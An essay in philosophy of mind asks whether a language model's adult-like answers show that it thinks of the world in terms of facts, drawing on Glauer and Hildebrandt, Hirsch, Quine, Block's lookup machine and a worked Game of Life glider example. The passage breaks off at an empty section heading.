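# Whether behavioural performance shows that an AI system refers to facts as humans do

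## What it means to refer to a fact

People refer to facts whenever they say or think that something is so, for example that this apple is green or that it is 35 °C in the room. Computer systems now produce sentences of the same kind, and the best of them match or exceed human experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But answering as an adult would does not settle whether a system also thinks of the world as an adult does, as made up of facts that hold or fail to hold whatever anyone believes. Glauer and Hildebrandt (2020) raised a similar doubt in a dispute about small children. In *No facts without perspectives*, they argued that a child may respond correctly to what adults call facts without yet thinking in terms of facts. Their paper mentions machines, such as a thermostat and a lie detector,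 only as illustrations, so applying the argument to today's AI systems extends it beyond the case of children.

### Facts and their neighbours

The apple is an object. Its being green is a state of affairs, a way things could be. A state of affairs contains an object and a property, in some sense that philosophers argue about, and it either obtains or does not. If the apple is red, its being green is still a state of affairs, but one that does not obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* uses a school probability exercise to motivate the idea. Two dice can fall in thirty-six ways, two of which add up to eleven, so the chance of an eleven is 2/36. Only one of these outcomes comes about on any throw, but the calculation requires counting the others too.

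A fact is a state of affairs that obtains. This is one of three popular views listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007). The others are that a fact is a true proposition (or some other bearer of truth), or that it is an entity of its own kind in which objects have properties or stand in relations. Glauer and Hildebrandt take the state-of-affairs view, and add that a fact obtains independently of anyone's perspective. If this apple is green, it is green even if everyone who looks at it thinks it is red, or if nobody looks at it.

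A proposition is what someone believes or asserts, and it is true or false. It is easy to run propositions together with states of affairs, since the proposition that the apple is green is true exactly when the apple's being green obtains. On the usual account, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, they come apart when one counts them. Suppose a woman sees the apple on the table, sees it again in a mirror, and takes the reflection for a second apple. She may believe that this apple is green and doubt that that one is. So there are two propositions here, of which she accepts one, but only a single state of affairs, because there is one apple and one colour. The encyclopedia's own case is Marilyn Monroe's being an actress, which is the same state of affairs as Norma Jean Baker's being an actress, although a person can believe the one thing and doubt the other. (Usage varies a good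 deal. Some philosophers call states of affairs "propositions", and others keep "state of affairs" for what actually obtains.)

Events also differ from facts, because they happen at a particular place and time. The apple's ripening took place in a certain orchard over certain weeks, but the fact that it ripened holds anywhere and at any later date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) gives the example of Caesar's death, which occurred in Rome in 44 BCE, although it is as much a fact here and now that he died as it was there and then. Not everyone accepts this separation, and some philosophers treat events and facts as two kinds of state of affairs. In any case, a creature could deal very well with green apples without drawing any of these distinctions, and the dispute over AI systems is about that possibility.

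### Two kinds of reference

Glauer and Hildebrandt use "ontology" in a psychological sense, to mean the way a cognitive system structures its environment. In philosophy the word usually means an inventory of what there is, or the study of what there is. Human adults structure their environment into objects that have or lack properties, and they think of an object's having a property as a fact. Another system might register only features at places, such as green and round here, without attributing them to a particular apple. It would then have no view, right or wrong, about the apple as one thing among others.

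Glauer and Hildebrandt also use "reference" in an unusually broad way. Ordinarily, a name refers to its bearer, or a speaker uses words to refer to something. On their usage, a system can refer to a thing just by responding to it systematically, so nearly anything with a sensor qualifies. Since it is then almost trivial that a system refers to facts, the question still worth asking is how it does so.

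To answer that, they borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between reference *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Their example is the sentence "Lois Lane believes that Superman cannot fly." Lois knows Clark Kent as a colleague and Superman as the hero she most admires, but she does not recognise that they are the same man, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* also recounts. On the de re reading, the reporter can pick out the man in the reporter's own terms, so the sentence is true because Lois believes that Clark Kent cannot fly, and he is the man we call Superman. The de dicto reading has to respect Lois's terms, so the sentence is false because she would deny that Superman cannot fly.

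Philosophers have used the terms "de re" and "de dicto" in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* begins with an ambiguity that W. V. Quine noticed in "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". Ralph may think that there are spies, or he may suspect a particular person. In this first sense, the difference lies in the grammar of the report. In a second sense, which fits the case of Lois, a report is de re if swapping two names for the same thing inside it doesn't change its truth. In a third sense, a report is de re if it ascribes a property directly to a thing, however anyone thinks of that thing.

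Glauer and Hildebrandt extend the distinction further than any of these. Lois and the person who reports her belief share an ontology. Both think in terms of people who can or cannot fly, and they differ only over whether two names belong to the same person. The extended distinction also covers systems whose view of the world may contain no objects and properties. Suppose that it is 35 °C in a room. A thermostat flicks a switch, a bird flies off to a colder place, a dog takes a nap, and a young child says "Hot, hot!" All four respond to what an adult would call the fact that it is 35 °C in the room, and so all four refer to that fact de re. To refer to it de dicto, they must also structure their surroundings into facts, as adults do. The illustration assumes that none of them does, which is uncontroversial for the thermostat but is the point in dispute for the child.

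A de re description does not specify a system's inner workings, so it does not rule out workings of the adult kind. An adult who opens the window at 35 °C also refers to the fact de re. Showing that something refers to facts de re therefore leaves open whether it also refers to them de dicto. Because de re descriptions leave out inner workings, on Glauer and Hildebrandt's view they do not by themselves explain anything, though they can summarise behaviour and support predictions. One can predict from such a description that the thermostat will click, but to explain the click one has to mention something inside it, such as a strip of metal that bends as it warms.

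### Implicit and explicit understanding

This distinction is easy to confuse with the more familiar one between implicit and explicit understanding. Speakers of a language follow many grammatical rules that most of them could not state. Their understanding of the rules is implicit and shows in what they are disposed to say and do. It becomes explicit when they have access to the rules themselves and can put them into words. Glauer and Hildebrandt hold that someone similarly has an implicit understanding of facts if she uses the concepts involved in thinking about facts according to the rules by which adults use them, whether or not she could state those rules. The contrast between implicit and explicit therefore applies only where there is already reference de dicto. If the thermostat follows none of the rules, it makes no sense to ask whether its grasp of them is implicit or explicit.

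The phrase "understanding a fact as a fact" can mean two things. It can mean that a child, unlike a thermostat, does more than react, because she follows the rule adults follow in treating something as a fact. It can also mean that she can state the rule, which asks far too much of a three-year-old and too much of most adults, few of whom could define a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection to the view that judgments represent states of affairs: a person who judges that Sam is sad thinks of Sam and of his sadness, but may lack the concept of a state of affairs. Glauer and Hildebrandt can accept this if having the concept means being able to spell it out, but not if it means following the rules.

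The same ambiguity misleads in the opposite direction with language models. A model can define "fact" well and contrast facts with states of affairs, because its training text contains many such definitions. But if explicit understanding presupposes implicit understanding, the definition is evidence of understanding only if the rule it expresses also governs what the model does elsewhere. Glauer and Hildebrandt do not apply their scheme this way, though the application follows from it fairly readily.

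### The dispute about children

Their paper targets an account of how young children make sense of what people do, proposed by Roessler and Perner, a philosopher and a psychologist. In *Pro-social cognition*, Roessler and Perner (2015) compared three explanations of why Max takes an umbrella. He takes it in order to stay dry, or because he wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep him dry, or because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it. The third explanation appeals to the merits of the situation and to what works, without mentioning Max's beliefs. On Roessler and Perner's account, a child can make sense of Max's action through objective facts that count in favour of it before she can explain anything by beliefs and desires.

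The account would explain a well-known mistake. Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* describes a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A puppet called Maxi sees his chocolate go into a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is away. When experimenters ask where Maxi will look, most three-year-olds point to the green cupboard, where the chocolate is. Children begin to give the adult answer, the blue cupboard, at around four or five. If the younger children go by objective facts alone, we would expect them to choose the green cupboard, because the chocolate being there is a good reason to look there.

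Roessler and Perner see a difficulty in their own account. A fact can hardly be Max's own reason for acting unless he is aware of it, and so knows it, but it is unclear whether a child who lacks the concept of belief can have the concept of knowledge. They look for a solution in communication, since young children can already influence people by pointing and talking, and what those people then do often makes sense in light of what was pointed out. Glauer and Hildebrandt think the problem is more fundamental. If the claim is that children refer to facts de re, it explains nothing and gives facts no priority over beliefs, since children also refer to other people's mental states de re, as even a lie detector does. If the claim is that children refer to facts de dicto, it credits them with an ontology that, Glauer and Hildebrandt go on to argue, nobody can have without grasping that there are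 different perspectives on the same facts. The account would then presuppose an understanding that it says children develop only later.

The essay in Cognition and Culture raises two other objections to the account. It questions whether a fact can cause an action unless the agent represents it, and it points out that the test asks children to predict what Maxi will do, not to explain it. Both are objections to a theory of action explanation and would have little bearing on machines. The objection from the two kinds of reference applies to machines more readily, because it concerns what we can infer when a subject gets things right.

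### The question for a language model

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network has layers of simple processing units ("neurons"), joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or "weight". In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text. Given the words "The apple on the table is", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model will do better on similar text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The features that the network comes to use emerge from these adjustments; engineers don't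 write them in.

In post-training, developers then train the model further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on human raters' preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, on whether the output proves correct when checked. Newer "reasoning systems" also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, and many models now take in images and sound as well as text.

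The methods just described adjust a system according to how well its outputs match what people wrote, please a rater, or pass a check. These criteria do not require the system to divide up the world in any particular way. They still allow the adult way, since representing apples and whether they are green may be the best way to predict what people write about apples.

Suppose a system gives the same answers as human adults in every condition tested so far. If its answers vary systematically with the facts, it refers to facts de re, by definition. This holds even if the temperature reaches the model through a thermometer and a typed sentence, just as it holds for a thermostat, which the temperature reaches through a metal strip. The question is whether the tests also show reference to facts de dicto. Glauer and Hildebrandt hold that behaving like an adult is no evidence of this, because different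 ontologies can produce the same behaviour over a wide range of conditions. Yet they also hold that implicit understanding is embodied in dispositions, that is, in what a subject would do, so behaviour in untested conditions matters too. A system might match adults in every tested condition and differ from them in others. If it would also match them in all the untested conditions, it is not obvious what more an implicit understanding of facts could require, unless it is something about how the answers are produced.

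## The argument that matching behaviour leaves the ontology open

Glauer and Hildebrandt's reason for refusing to infer an ontology from behaviour fits into five steps.

1. Many different ontologies would allow a subject to coordinate its behaviour with its surroundings.
2. Many of those ontologies lead to the same behaviour over a wide range of conditions.
3. So a subject that behaves as human adults do over such a range may have the adult ontology, or it may have one of the others.
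4. So sameness of behaviour does not show sameness of ontology.
5. A subject with the adult ontology would behave as adults do, so a difference in behaviour may reveal a difference in ontology.

Steps 4 and 5 each have a cautious and a bold version. The cautious version of step 4, that matching behaviour does not prove a matching ontology, follows directly from step 3. Glauer and Hildebrandt also assert the bold version, that similar behaviour is by itself no evidence of a similar ontology. They state step 5 boldly too, writing that differences in behaviour show a difference in ontology, rather than that they may show one. Probabilistic reasoning about evidence counts against both bold versions.

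### Three imaginary infants

The idea behind the first two steps comes from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, who in 1997 replied to a paper by the psychologist Fei Xu on how infants conceive of objects. In a well-known experiment, a toy comes out from behind a left-hand screen and goes back, an identical toy does the same on the right, and nothing crosses the gap between the screens. Infants then look longer if the screens lift to reveal one toy than if they reveal two. Psychologists usually infer that infants expect an object to move along a continuous path, and so don't expect one toy to have made both appearances.

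Hirsch pointed out that infants with quite different ontologies could be surprised by the same thing. Casati (2003), in *Representational Advantages*, quotes his example of an infant who treats any portion of space and time as an object, however scattered. For her, the toys on the left and right can be two pieces of one object. She is surprised because she does not expect that kind of discontinuity or, in Casati's elaboration, because she does not expect a scattered object to lose a piece. Hirsch called such infants Quineans, after W. V. Quine, and imagined two other kinds, whom Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel (2020) also describe in *Coming from a world without objects*. Humeans, after David Hume, divide the world into momentary events and the relations between them. A Humean infant could have learned that an appearance on each side usually leads to two appearances side by side when the screens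 go up. Strawsonians, after P. F. Strawson, register features at places. A Strawsonian infant would expect toy-like features in both places and find them in only one. None of the three thinks of a toy as a single thing that lasts through time, yet all of them would look longer at the display that surprises adults.

Hirsch did not believe that real infants are like this. According to *Trees and Tables versus Crackpot Ontology* (Kitsik 2012), a review of his collected essays, he holds that people have an innate disposition to pick out objects. Someone faced with a heap of strange items could still tell them apart and follow each one, even if she could not classify any of them as a cup or a cat. Hirsch concludes that she must have a concept of an object as such. He uses the imaginary infants to show a gap in an inference, and one can accept the gap while thinking, as he does, that the conclusion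 is true.

Casati describes the gap more generally. A claim that a subject favours solid, bounded objects may concern only what it responds to, or it may concern how the world looks to it. A creature that is always delighted by lemons may represent them as three-dimensional objects, or it may represent yellow circles, if nearly everything yellow and round in its surroundings is a lemon. Experimenters can test which by showing it a yellow disc, but Casati doubts that such controls can go far enough for very abstract categories.

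One of his examples comes from research on adults. In an experiment on attention, people saw a line drawn across a square with a gap in one side. They could report two properties of the square without any loss of accuracy, but they did worse when one property belonged to the square and the other to the line. The standard explanation is that attention favours properties of a single object. Casati suggests that the people might instead have seen one object with three parts, namely the line and the two halves of the square, and that attention favours properties of a single part. The published result fits both. (A further experiment could separate them, by asking about two properties that lie in opposite halves of the square. On Casati's alternative, accuracy should then fall.)

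### Cells and gliders

Glauer and Hildebrandt's own illustration is the Game of Life, a computer simulation devised by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of square cells, each live or dead. A cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

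Let the first coordinate count columns to the right and the second count rows downwards, and start with live cells at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2). The dead cell (0,1) has three live neighbours, at (1,0), (0,2) and (1,2), so it becomes live. The live cell (1,0) has only one live neighbour, at (2,1), so it dies. Working through the rest of the grid in the same way gives four generations:

| Generation | Live cells | Newly live | Newly dead |
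|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) | | |
| 1 | (0,1), (2,1), (1,2), (2,2), (1,3) | (0,1), (1,3) | (1,0), (0,2) |
| 2 | (2,1), (0,2), (2,2), (1,3), (2,3) | (0,2), (2,3) | (0,1), (1,2) |
| 3 | (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) | (1,1), (3,2) | (2,1), (0,2) |
| 4 | (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3) | (2,1), (3,3) | (1,1), (2,2) |

Generation 4 is generation 0 with 1 added to every coordinate. Anyone watching the simulation sees a small creature, which players call a glider, crawling towards the bottom right, but no cell has moved and nothing has passed from one cell to another.

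Imagine two observers. The first thinks only of cells and applies the rule to each of them. The second thinks of the glider as a thing that moves one square diagonally every four generations, repeating the same cycle of shapes. To predict which cells will be live in generation 40, the first observer has to work through forty steps, while the second adds 10 to both coordinates of each starting live cell and gets the same answer at once. As long as nothing else is on the grid, the two will give the same answer to any question about which cells are live, so those answers can't show which observer gave them.

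The agreement ends when the glider meets another pattern. Suppose the grid also contains a block, a square of four live cells at (4,4), (5,4), (4,5) and (5,5). By itself a block never changes, because each of its cells always has three live neighbours. The glider's first two generations are the same as before. In generation 3, two extra cells, (3,3) and (3,4), become live because they now have neighbours in both patterns. Generation 4 has six live cells, at (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (5,4), (3,5) and (5,5), and generation 5 has three, at (2,2), (4,4) and (4,5). In generation 6 the grid is empty.

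The first observer can work this out with the rule she already has. The second knows only that the glider keeps moving diagonally, which would put it on top of the block by generation 8. Learning that gliders and blocks destroy each other would not be enough either. If the block starts two columns further to the right, the patterns first affect each other in generation 8, and three generations later ten cells are live. The second observer needs a separate law for each way two patterns can meet, or he has to look at the cells.

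If he does learn enough of these laws, his answers will agree with hers again over a still wider range. So a test on a collision can rule out the simple diagonal-motion account, but not every account in terms of moving things. Even so, the collision is a better test than the empty grid, because before he learns the extra laws the two observers would answer it differently. (The example also has a limit that Glauer and Hildebrandt acknowledge. They do not say that either way of seeing the grid is the correct one, and a person can switch between the two at will.)

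### Why Quine is an awkward ally

Quine made a similar argument about language in *Word and Object* (1960). His conclusion was more radical than Glauer and Hildebrandt's and is in tension with it, although their argument can naturally be read as applying his to children.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who meets a speaker of a language she knows nothing about. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. He assents when a rabbit is in view and dissents when an owl is. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief temporal stage of one. A second translator could therefore write "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", and his translation would fit every assent and dissent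 equally well.

Quine argued that the translator can't settle what "gavagai" refers to by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would rule out rabbit parts, since an ear is not a foot, but only if she already knew which of the speaker's expressions means "is the same as". If the expression she has chosen means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will also say yes while talking about parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the case against Quine, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard thought that a determined rival translator could always adjust the rest of the dictionary to fit.

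From this Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right, and so no hidden fact about which of the two ontologies the speaker has. Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond their evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables or trees. Quine answered that translation is different, because the rival translations remain possible even after we have settled on a complete theory of nature and, with it, all the physical facts. Since he thought that all facts depend on physical facts, he held that nothing was left to make one translation right.

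Glauer and Hildebrandt can't accept this conclusion, because their argument requires there to be a fact about how a child structures her surroundings. On Quine's view, when her behaviour and dispositions don't settle how she does this, there is no such fact, and the same is true of adults.

Glauer and Hildebrandt can avoid this problem, though, because by an "ontology" they mean something about the inner workings of a brain or computer network. The only physical facts Quine counted as relevant to meaning were facts about observable behaviour and dispositions to it. Glauer and Hildebrandt can accept his rival translations as examples of what behaviour leaves open, and deny that the facts about behaviour are the only relevant ones. But the inner workings would then have to settle what behaviour does not, and it is far from obvious what one would look for in a brain or a network to establish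 that it represents rabbits and not undetached rabbit-parts.

According to Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, Quine also thought that the ontology behind adult language is a cultural product and that babies start with only degrees of perceptual similarity. Carey used evidence from infants against this view. Quine's argument about "gavagai" is a separate issue. Hill (2011), in *Can Carey answer Quine?*, maintains that it survives her experimental data, although he thinks that an a priori argument defeats it.

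### How much a match is worth

Suppose, then, that there is a fact about a subject's ontology and that behaviour does not prove what it is. It could still be evidence. A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. In terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (probability of a pass with the adult ontology ÷ probability of a pass with the rival ontology)

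Suppose a subject either thinks in terms of objects and facts or is a feature-tracker, which forms expectations from patterns of features alone. Suppose also that the two are equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. If both kinds of subject would pass a certain test 95% of the time, the ratio of those probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Even a thousand passes would leave them at 1 to 1. In this situation, even the bold version of Glauer and Hildebrandt's claim is right.

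But suppose that a feature-tracker would pass only half the time. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9, and one pass raises the probability of the adult ontology from 0.5 to about 0.66. Five independent passes multiply the odds by 1.9⁵, or about 24.8, which raises the probability to about 0.96. So similar behaviour can be good evidence of a similar ontology if the rival ontology made the similarity unlikely. Hirsch seems to have allowed for this, since Hildebrandt and colleagues quote him as asking for principled reasons to think that some ontological schemes are likelier than others to support certain expectations. Such reasons are needed to estimate the two probabilities.

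The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities and on whether the tests are independent. If the adult ontology starts with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same five passes raise it only to about 0.73. If all five tests contain the same give-away cue, a feature-tracker that finds the cue will pass all of them, so five passes provide little more evidence than one.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes Joseph Weizenbaum's early computer program that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searched the user's remarks for words such as "father" or "everybody" and replied with a stock question about them. People who chatted with it casually were often taken in, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. It rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities. A short,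 friendly chat therefore gave almost no evidence of understanding, because a program that understood nothing was likely to pass, and sustained questioning by a sceptic was a much better test.

By this calculation, a language model's match with human answers is weak evidence about its ontology when the questions resemble its training data. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles human text, so we would expect a close match on such questions whatever its ontology. A match is more informative when the questions are unlike anything in the training data and a system that relied on patterns in the text would probably get them wrong.

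We can always describe a subject that has no objects or facts in its ontology but whose expectations match those of adults in every condition anyone will ever try. No test can rule out this rival. Suppose the adult ontology starts with a probability of 0.5, a feature-tracker with 0.4, and the perfect mimic with 0.1. After five passed tests, the feature-tracker has fallen to about 0.03 and the adult ontology has risen to about 0.81. Further passes can never raise the adult ontology above 5/6, or about 0.83, because each pass raises the probability of the mimic by the same factor.

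Casati takes rivals like the mimic very seriously. When the psychologist Paul Bloom told him that experimenters could test alternatives such as Hirsch's, Casati answered that each test would settle the matter for only one alternative, when there may be countless others. The calculation partly answers this objection, since a single test is evidence against every rival on which the result was unlikely, so they need not be tested one by one. The test does not help with rivals that predicted the result.

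When a rival explanation fits the same behaviour, how much we should believe it depends on how probable it was beforehand. In *Do Infants Represent Objects?*, a set of notes replying to Glauer and Hildebrandt, Butterfill (2022) distinguishes the mere possibility of a feature-based explanation from an independently supported hypothesis about the patterns in which features behave. Psychologists who think infants represent objects claim to have refuted the feature-based theories that people actually held, not to have shown that such an explanation is logically impossible. A rival built afterwards to fit the results deserves a low probability unless there is some other reason to believe it. For children, Hildebrandt and colleagues do offer other reasons, including computer models that reproduce infants' behaviour without representing objects.

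### When the match is total

The argument so far concerns a finite set of tests. Suppose instead that a system would match human adults in every possible condition, including those nobody will ever test. Step 2 covers only a wide range of conditions, so it no longer applies. Ned Block argued that even then, the behaviour would not settle whether the system is intelligent.

Block was attacking a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The refined version drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. This avoids several familiar objections to defining mental states by behaviour. For example, an intelligent machine that had a reason to act stupid would still have the capacity to act intelligently.

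Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its answers, an idea John McCarthy had mentioned in passing in 1956. The machine stores every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which the second party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with exactly everything typed so far, and types the reply that comes next. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge says, yet all it does is match strings of characters. Block concludes that the intelligence on display belongs entirely to the people who chose the conversations.

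Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge types only two hundred words in the hour and has ten choices for each, there are 10^200 possible conversations to store, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. This does not undermine Block's argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. A harder question is whether the machine fully matches human behaviour, since it has no stored replies after an hour. One can reply that a larger machine is possible for any given length of conversation, and that people can also talk for only a finite time.

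The machine also exposes a tension in Glauer and Hildebrandt's account, which locates implicit understanding in a subject's dispositions. Over the hour, the machine has all the right verbal dispositions. Asked whether the apple would still be green if everyone thought it red, it gives the reply that some sensible adult would have given. If dispositions are enough, it understands facts and refers to them de dicto. But Glauer and Hildebrandt also say that de dicto descriptions must capture a system's inner workings, and nothing in the machine corresponds to the apple, or to its being green rather than merely seeming green. Their paper as a whole suggests that they would give priority to the inner workings and deny that the machine understands anything.

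That need not mean that every internal difference matters. Block imagines Martians who behave just like people but turn out to reason by different methods. Perhaps people draw inferences directly from sentences of their language, while Martians first translate the sentences into a logical notation. Block says it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for this reason, and that his own doctrine does not imply that they are. Similarly, a system could think in terms of facts even if its machinery differed greatly from a brain. The problem with the lookup machine is that it does nothing except find the next string, not that its workings are strange.

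For systems that exist, the example proves less than it may seem to. A language model with a trillion numerical weights has far too few of them to store 10^200 conversations. If it gives sensible replies across an enormous variety of new conversations, it must be using some more general procedure. That rules out a complete lookup table, but it doesn't tell us whether the procedure involves objects and facts, just as the answers about a lone glider do not tell us whether an observer thinks of cells. (Researchers have also found networks with equal outputs that compute them by different algorithms.)

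### Attitudes as the best interpretation of behaviour

Many philosophers would reject the idea of an ontology hidden behind the behaviour. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson held, in different ways, that having beliefs and other attitudes just is being a creature whose behaviour is best interpreted by ascribing them. On this interpretivist view, someone who ascribes a belief is not guessing at an inner item that might turn out to be missing.

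Dennett called his version the intentional stance. To take this stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if these predictions succeed reliably across a wide variety of cases, the system really has those beliefs. He used the Game of Life to explain why he thought this was more than a convenience. Its rules are not stated in terms of gliders, but an observer who thinks in those terms can predict in a moment what would otherwise take thousands of calculations. The pattern is in the grid whether or not anyone notices it. On this view, asking whether there is really a glider or only cells switching on and off wrongly assumes that we have to choose, and so does asking whether a language model really believes something or only multiplies numbers.

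Davidson, like Quine, began with an interpreter who faces an unknown language. She cannot work out what the speaker's words mean without knowing what he believes, or vice versa. She therefore has to work out both together from his behaviour, by assuming that he is mostly consistent and right about his surroundings. Davidson thought she could not find any meaning in his words without this assumption. Davidson also thought there was nothing more to know about the speaker's meanings and beliefs than an interpreter could learn from everything she might observe.

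In step 3, Glauer and Hildebrandt say that a subject may have a different ontology although its behaviour matches. An interpretivist will ask what that difference would consist in. If it would show in some untested condition, then behaviour can reveal it and we should test for it. If it would not show in any possible condition, the interpretivist sees no difference at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would always be available and that nothing objective would decide between them. But in that case the adult's ontology is open in the same way as the machine's.

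A second argument starts from Harnad's observation in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) that in practice everyone relies on some form of the Turing test when deciding whether another body has a mind. Glauer and Hildebrandt assume that human adults share an ontology. If matching behaviour were no evidence at all, they would have to support this assumption in some other way. They could point out that people have similar brains and upbringings, which is a good reason to expect similar ways of thinking but does not apply to computers. It would still be odd if decades of smooth conversation added no further evidence that people share an ontology.

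In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) draw on Dennett and Richard Rorty to argue that even among people, we attribute "real" understanding on the basis of behaviour, because doing so simplifies a complicated mechanism and lets us predict what it will do. They would therefore ask when it is reasonable to attribute understanding to a language model too.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), defending the view that a system like ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from plain descriptions of what the system does, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and defend these descriptions against the charge that they are metaphors. They think it is a mistake to start from either the low-level mechanics of a model or a general theory of mind.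 They then rely on ordinary connections between mental capacities, on which something that answers questions knows things, and something that knows a thing also believes it. Models make mistakes, but so do people, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever treat what models do as evidence of these states rather than as what defines them, so Block's argument against behaviourist definitions does not directly apply to their view.

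The dispute with Glauer and Hildebrandt is mostly about the first step. They could agree that a model answers questions if this is only a de re description, which implies nothing about knowledge. If "answers" means what it means when said of a person, the connections to knowledge and belief hold, but a sceptic will ask why the word applies to a model in that sense. Cappelen and Dever reply, in effect, that people who use the word of ChatGPT are speaking literally and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. How convincing this is again depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that a system could keep up such performances without the states that normally produce them.

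Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, they have not shown that language models share the human ontology. They themselves speculate that models may have alien contents, thoughts that fall outside any human conceptual scheme. A system could have beliefs of some kind without dividing the world into facts as adults do. An interpretivist can test whether it divides the world this way by asking whether an interpretation in terms of objects and facts predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than any other interpretation. Passing that test requires far more than a good score on an examination.

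The lookup machine remains the hardest case for interpretivists. They can say that it has beliefs, which few people find credible, that the best interpretation has to take account of how a system works, which concedes Block's main point, or that a machine that could not exist teaches us nothing. The third reply is reasonable if the question is what to conclude about actual systems. Nobody can store 10^200 conversations, so flexible and sensible behaviour over a very wide range is good evidence of something better than lookup. The reply is weaker as a defence of the claim that behaviour is all there is to having a belief.

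### When behaviour differs

Step 5 looks safer than step 4, since it needs only one discrepancy. If every subject with the adult ontology would give the adult answer, a subject that gives another answer does not have that ontology. Hildebrandt and colleagues apply this reasoning to object individuation. They say that a subject that can individuate objects must be able to infer reliably how many objects are involved when some of them pass behind a screen, whatever the objects look like. Failure then suggests that the subject can't individuate objects.

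The word "reliably" is the problem because, as Butterfill answers, other factors, such as the limits of working memory, can also cause failures. An adult who loses track of one of five identical cups in a conjuring trick still believes that there are cups. Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity supports this answer. A capacity leads to the right behaviour only if the subject wants to cooperate, understands the question and is able to produce an answer. A subject may fail to meet any of these internal conditions and still have the capacity. Van Dijk and colleagues make a similar point about language models. A model's failure on a cognitive test does not imply that it lacks the ability being tested, since the test may elicit that ability poorly, for example because of how a question is worded or what the task demands.

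On the earlier figures, a subject with the adult ontology fails 5% of the time and a feature-tracker 50%. A single failure therefore divides the odds on the adult ontology by ten, lowering its probability from 0.5 to about 0.09. This is strong evidence against the adult ontology, much stronger than a single pass is for it. But after five passes, one failure lowers the probability only from 0.96 to about 0.71. And if the test is so hard that even subjects with the adult ontology fail it 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to no lower than 0.44.

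A failure is better evidence when only one of the hypotheses predicts that kind of failure. Butterfill recommends looking for what he calls signature limits, mistakes peculiar to a particular system or model of the world. Suppose that an observer of the Game of Life says the glider will pass straight through the block. Carelessness in counting neighbours is unlikely to produce that answer, but a belief that the glider is a thing that always moves diagonally would. The same reasoning can support a shared ontology. If a subject makes a strange mistake that adults also make in the same conditions, this may be better evidence that it thinks as they do than a long run of correct answers, because there are usually more ways of being right about a glider or an apple than of being wrong in exactly the way adults are. But no one can say which mistakes would be evidence for or against thinking in terms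 of facts until it is clear what such thinking involves.

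## What thinking in terms of facts would require

Glauer and Hildebrandt examine what thinking in terms of facts involves by asking what a speaker must be able to do to use a simple assertion, "This apple over here is green", as adults do. They compare propositions to the numbers we use for weights. The relations between numbers match the relations between weights, even though numbers are not heavy, so we can learn about weights by studying the numbers. In the same way, relations between propositions are supposed to match relations between the thoughts of someone who thinks in terms of facts. A creature without language could therefore think in terms of facts if it were disposed to make the distinctions that a competent speaker makes.

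To use the words "apple" and "green", a speaker has to tell apples from other things and green from other colours. A creature that registers only features could do that too. But a speaker who says "this apple over here is green" also uses "this apple over here" to pick out one particular apple, and makes a claim about that apple that may be false.

### Here and there

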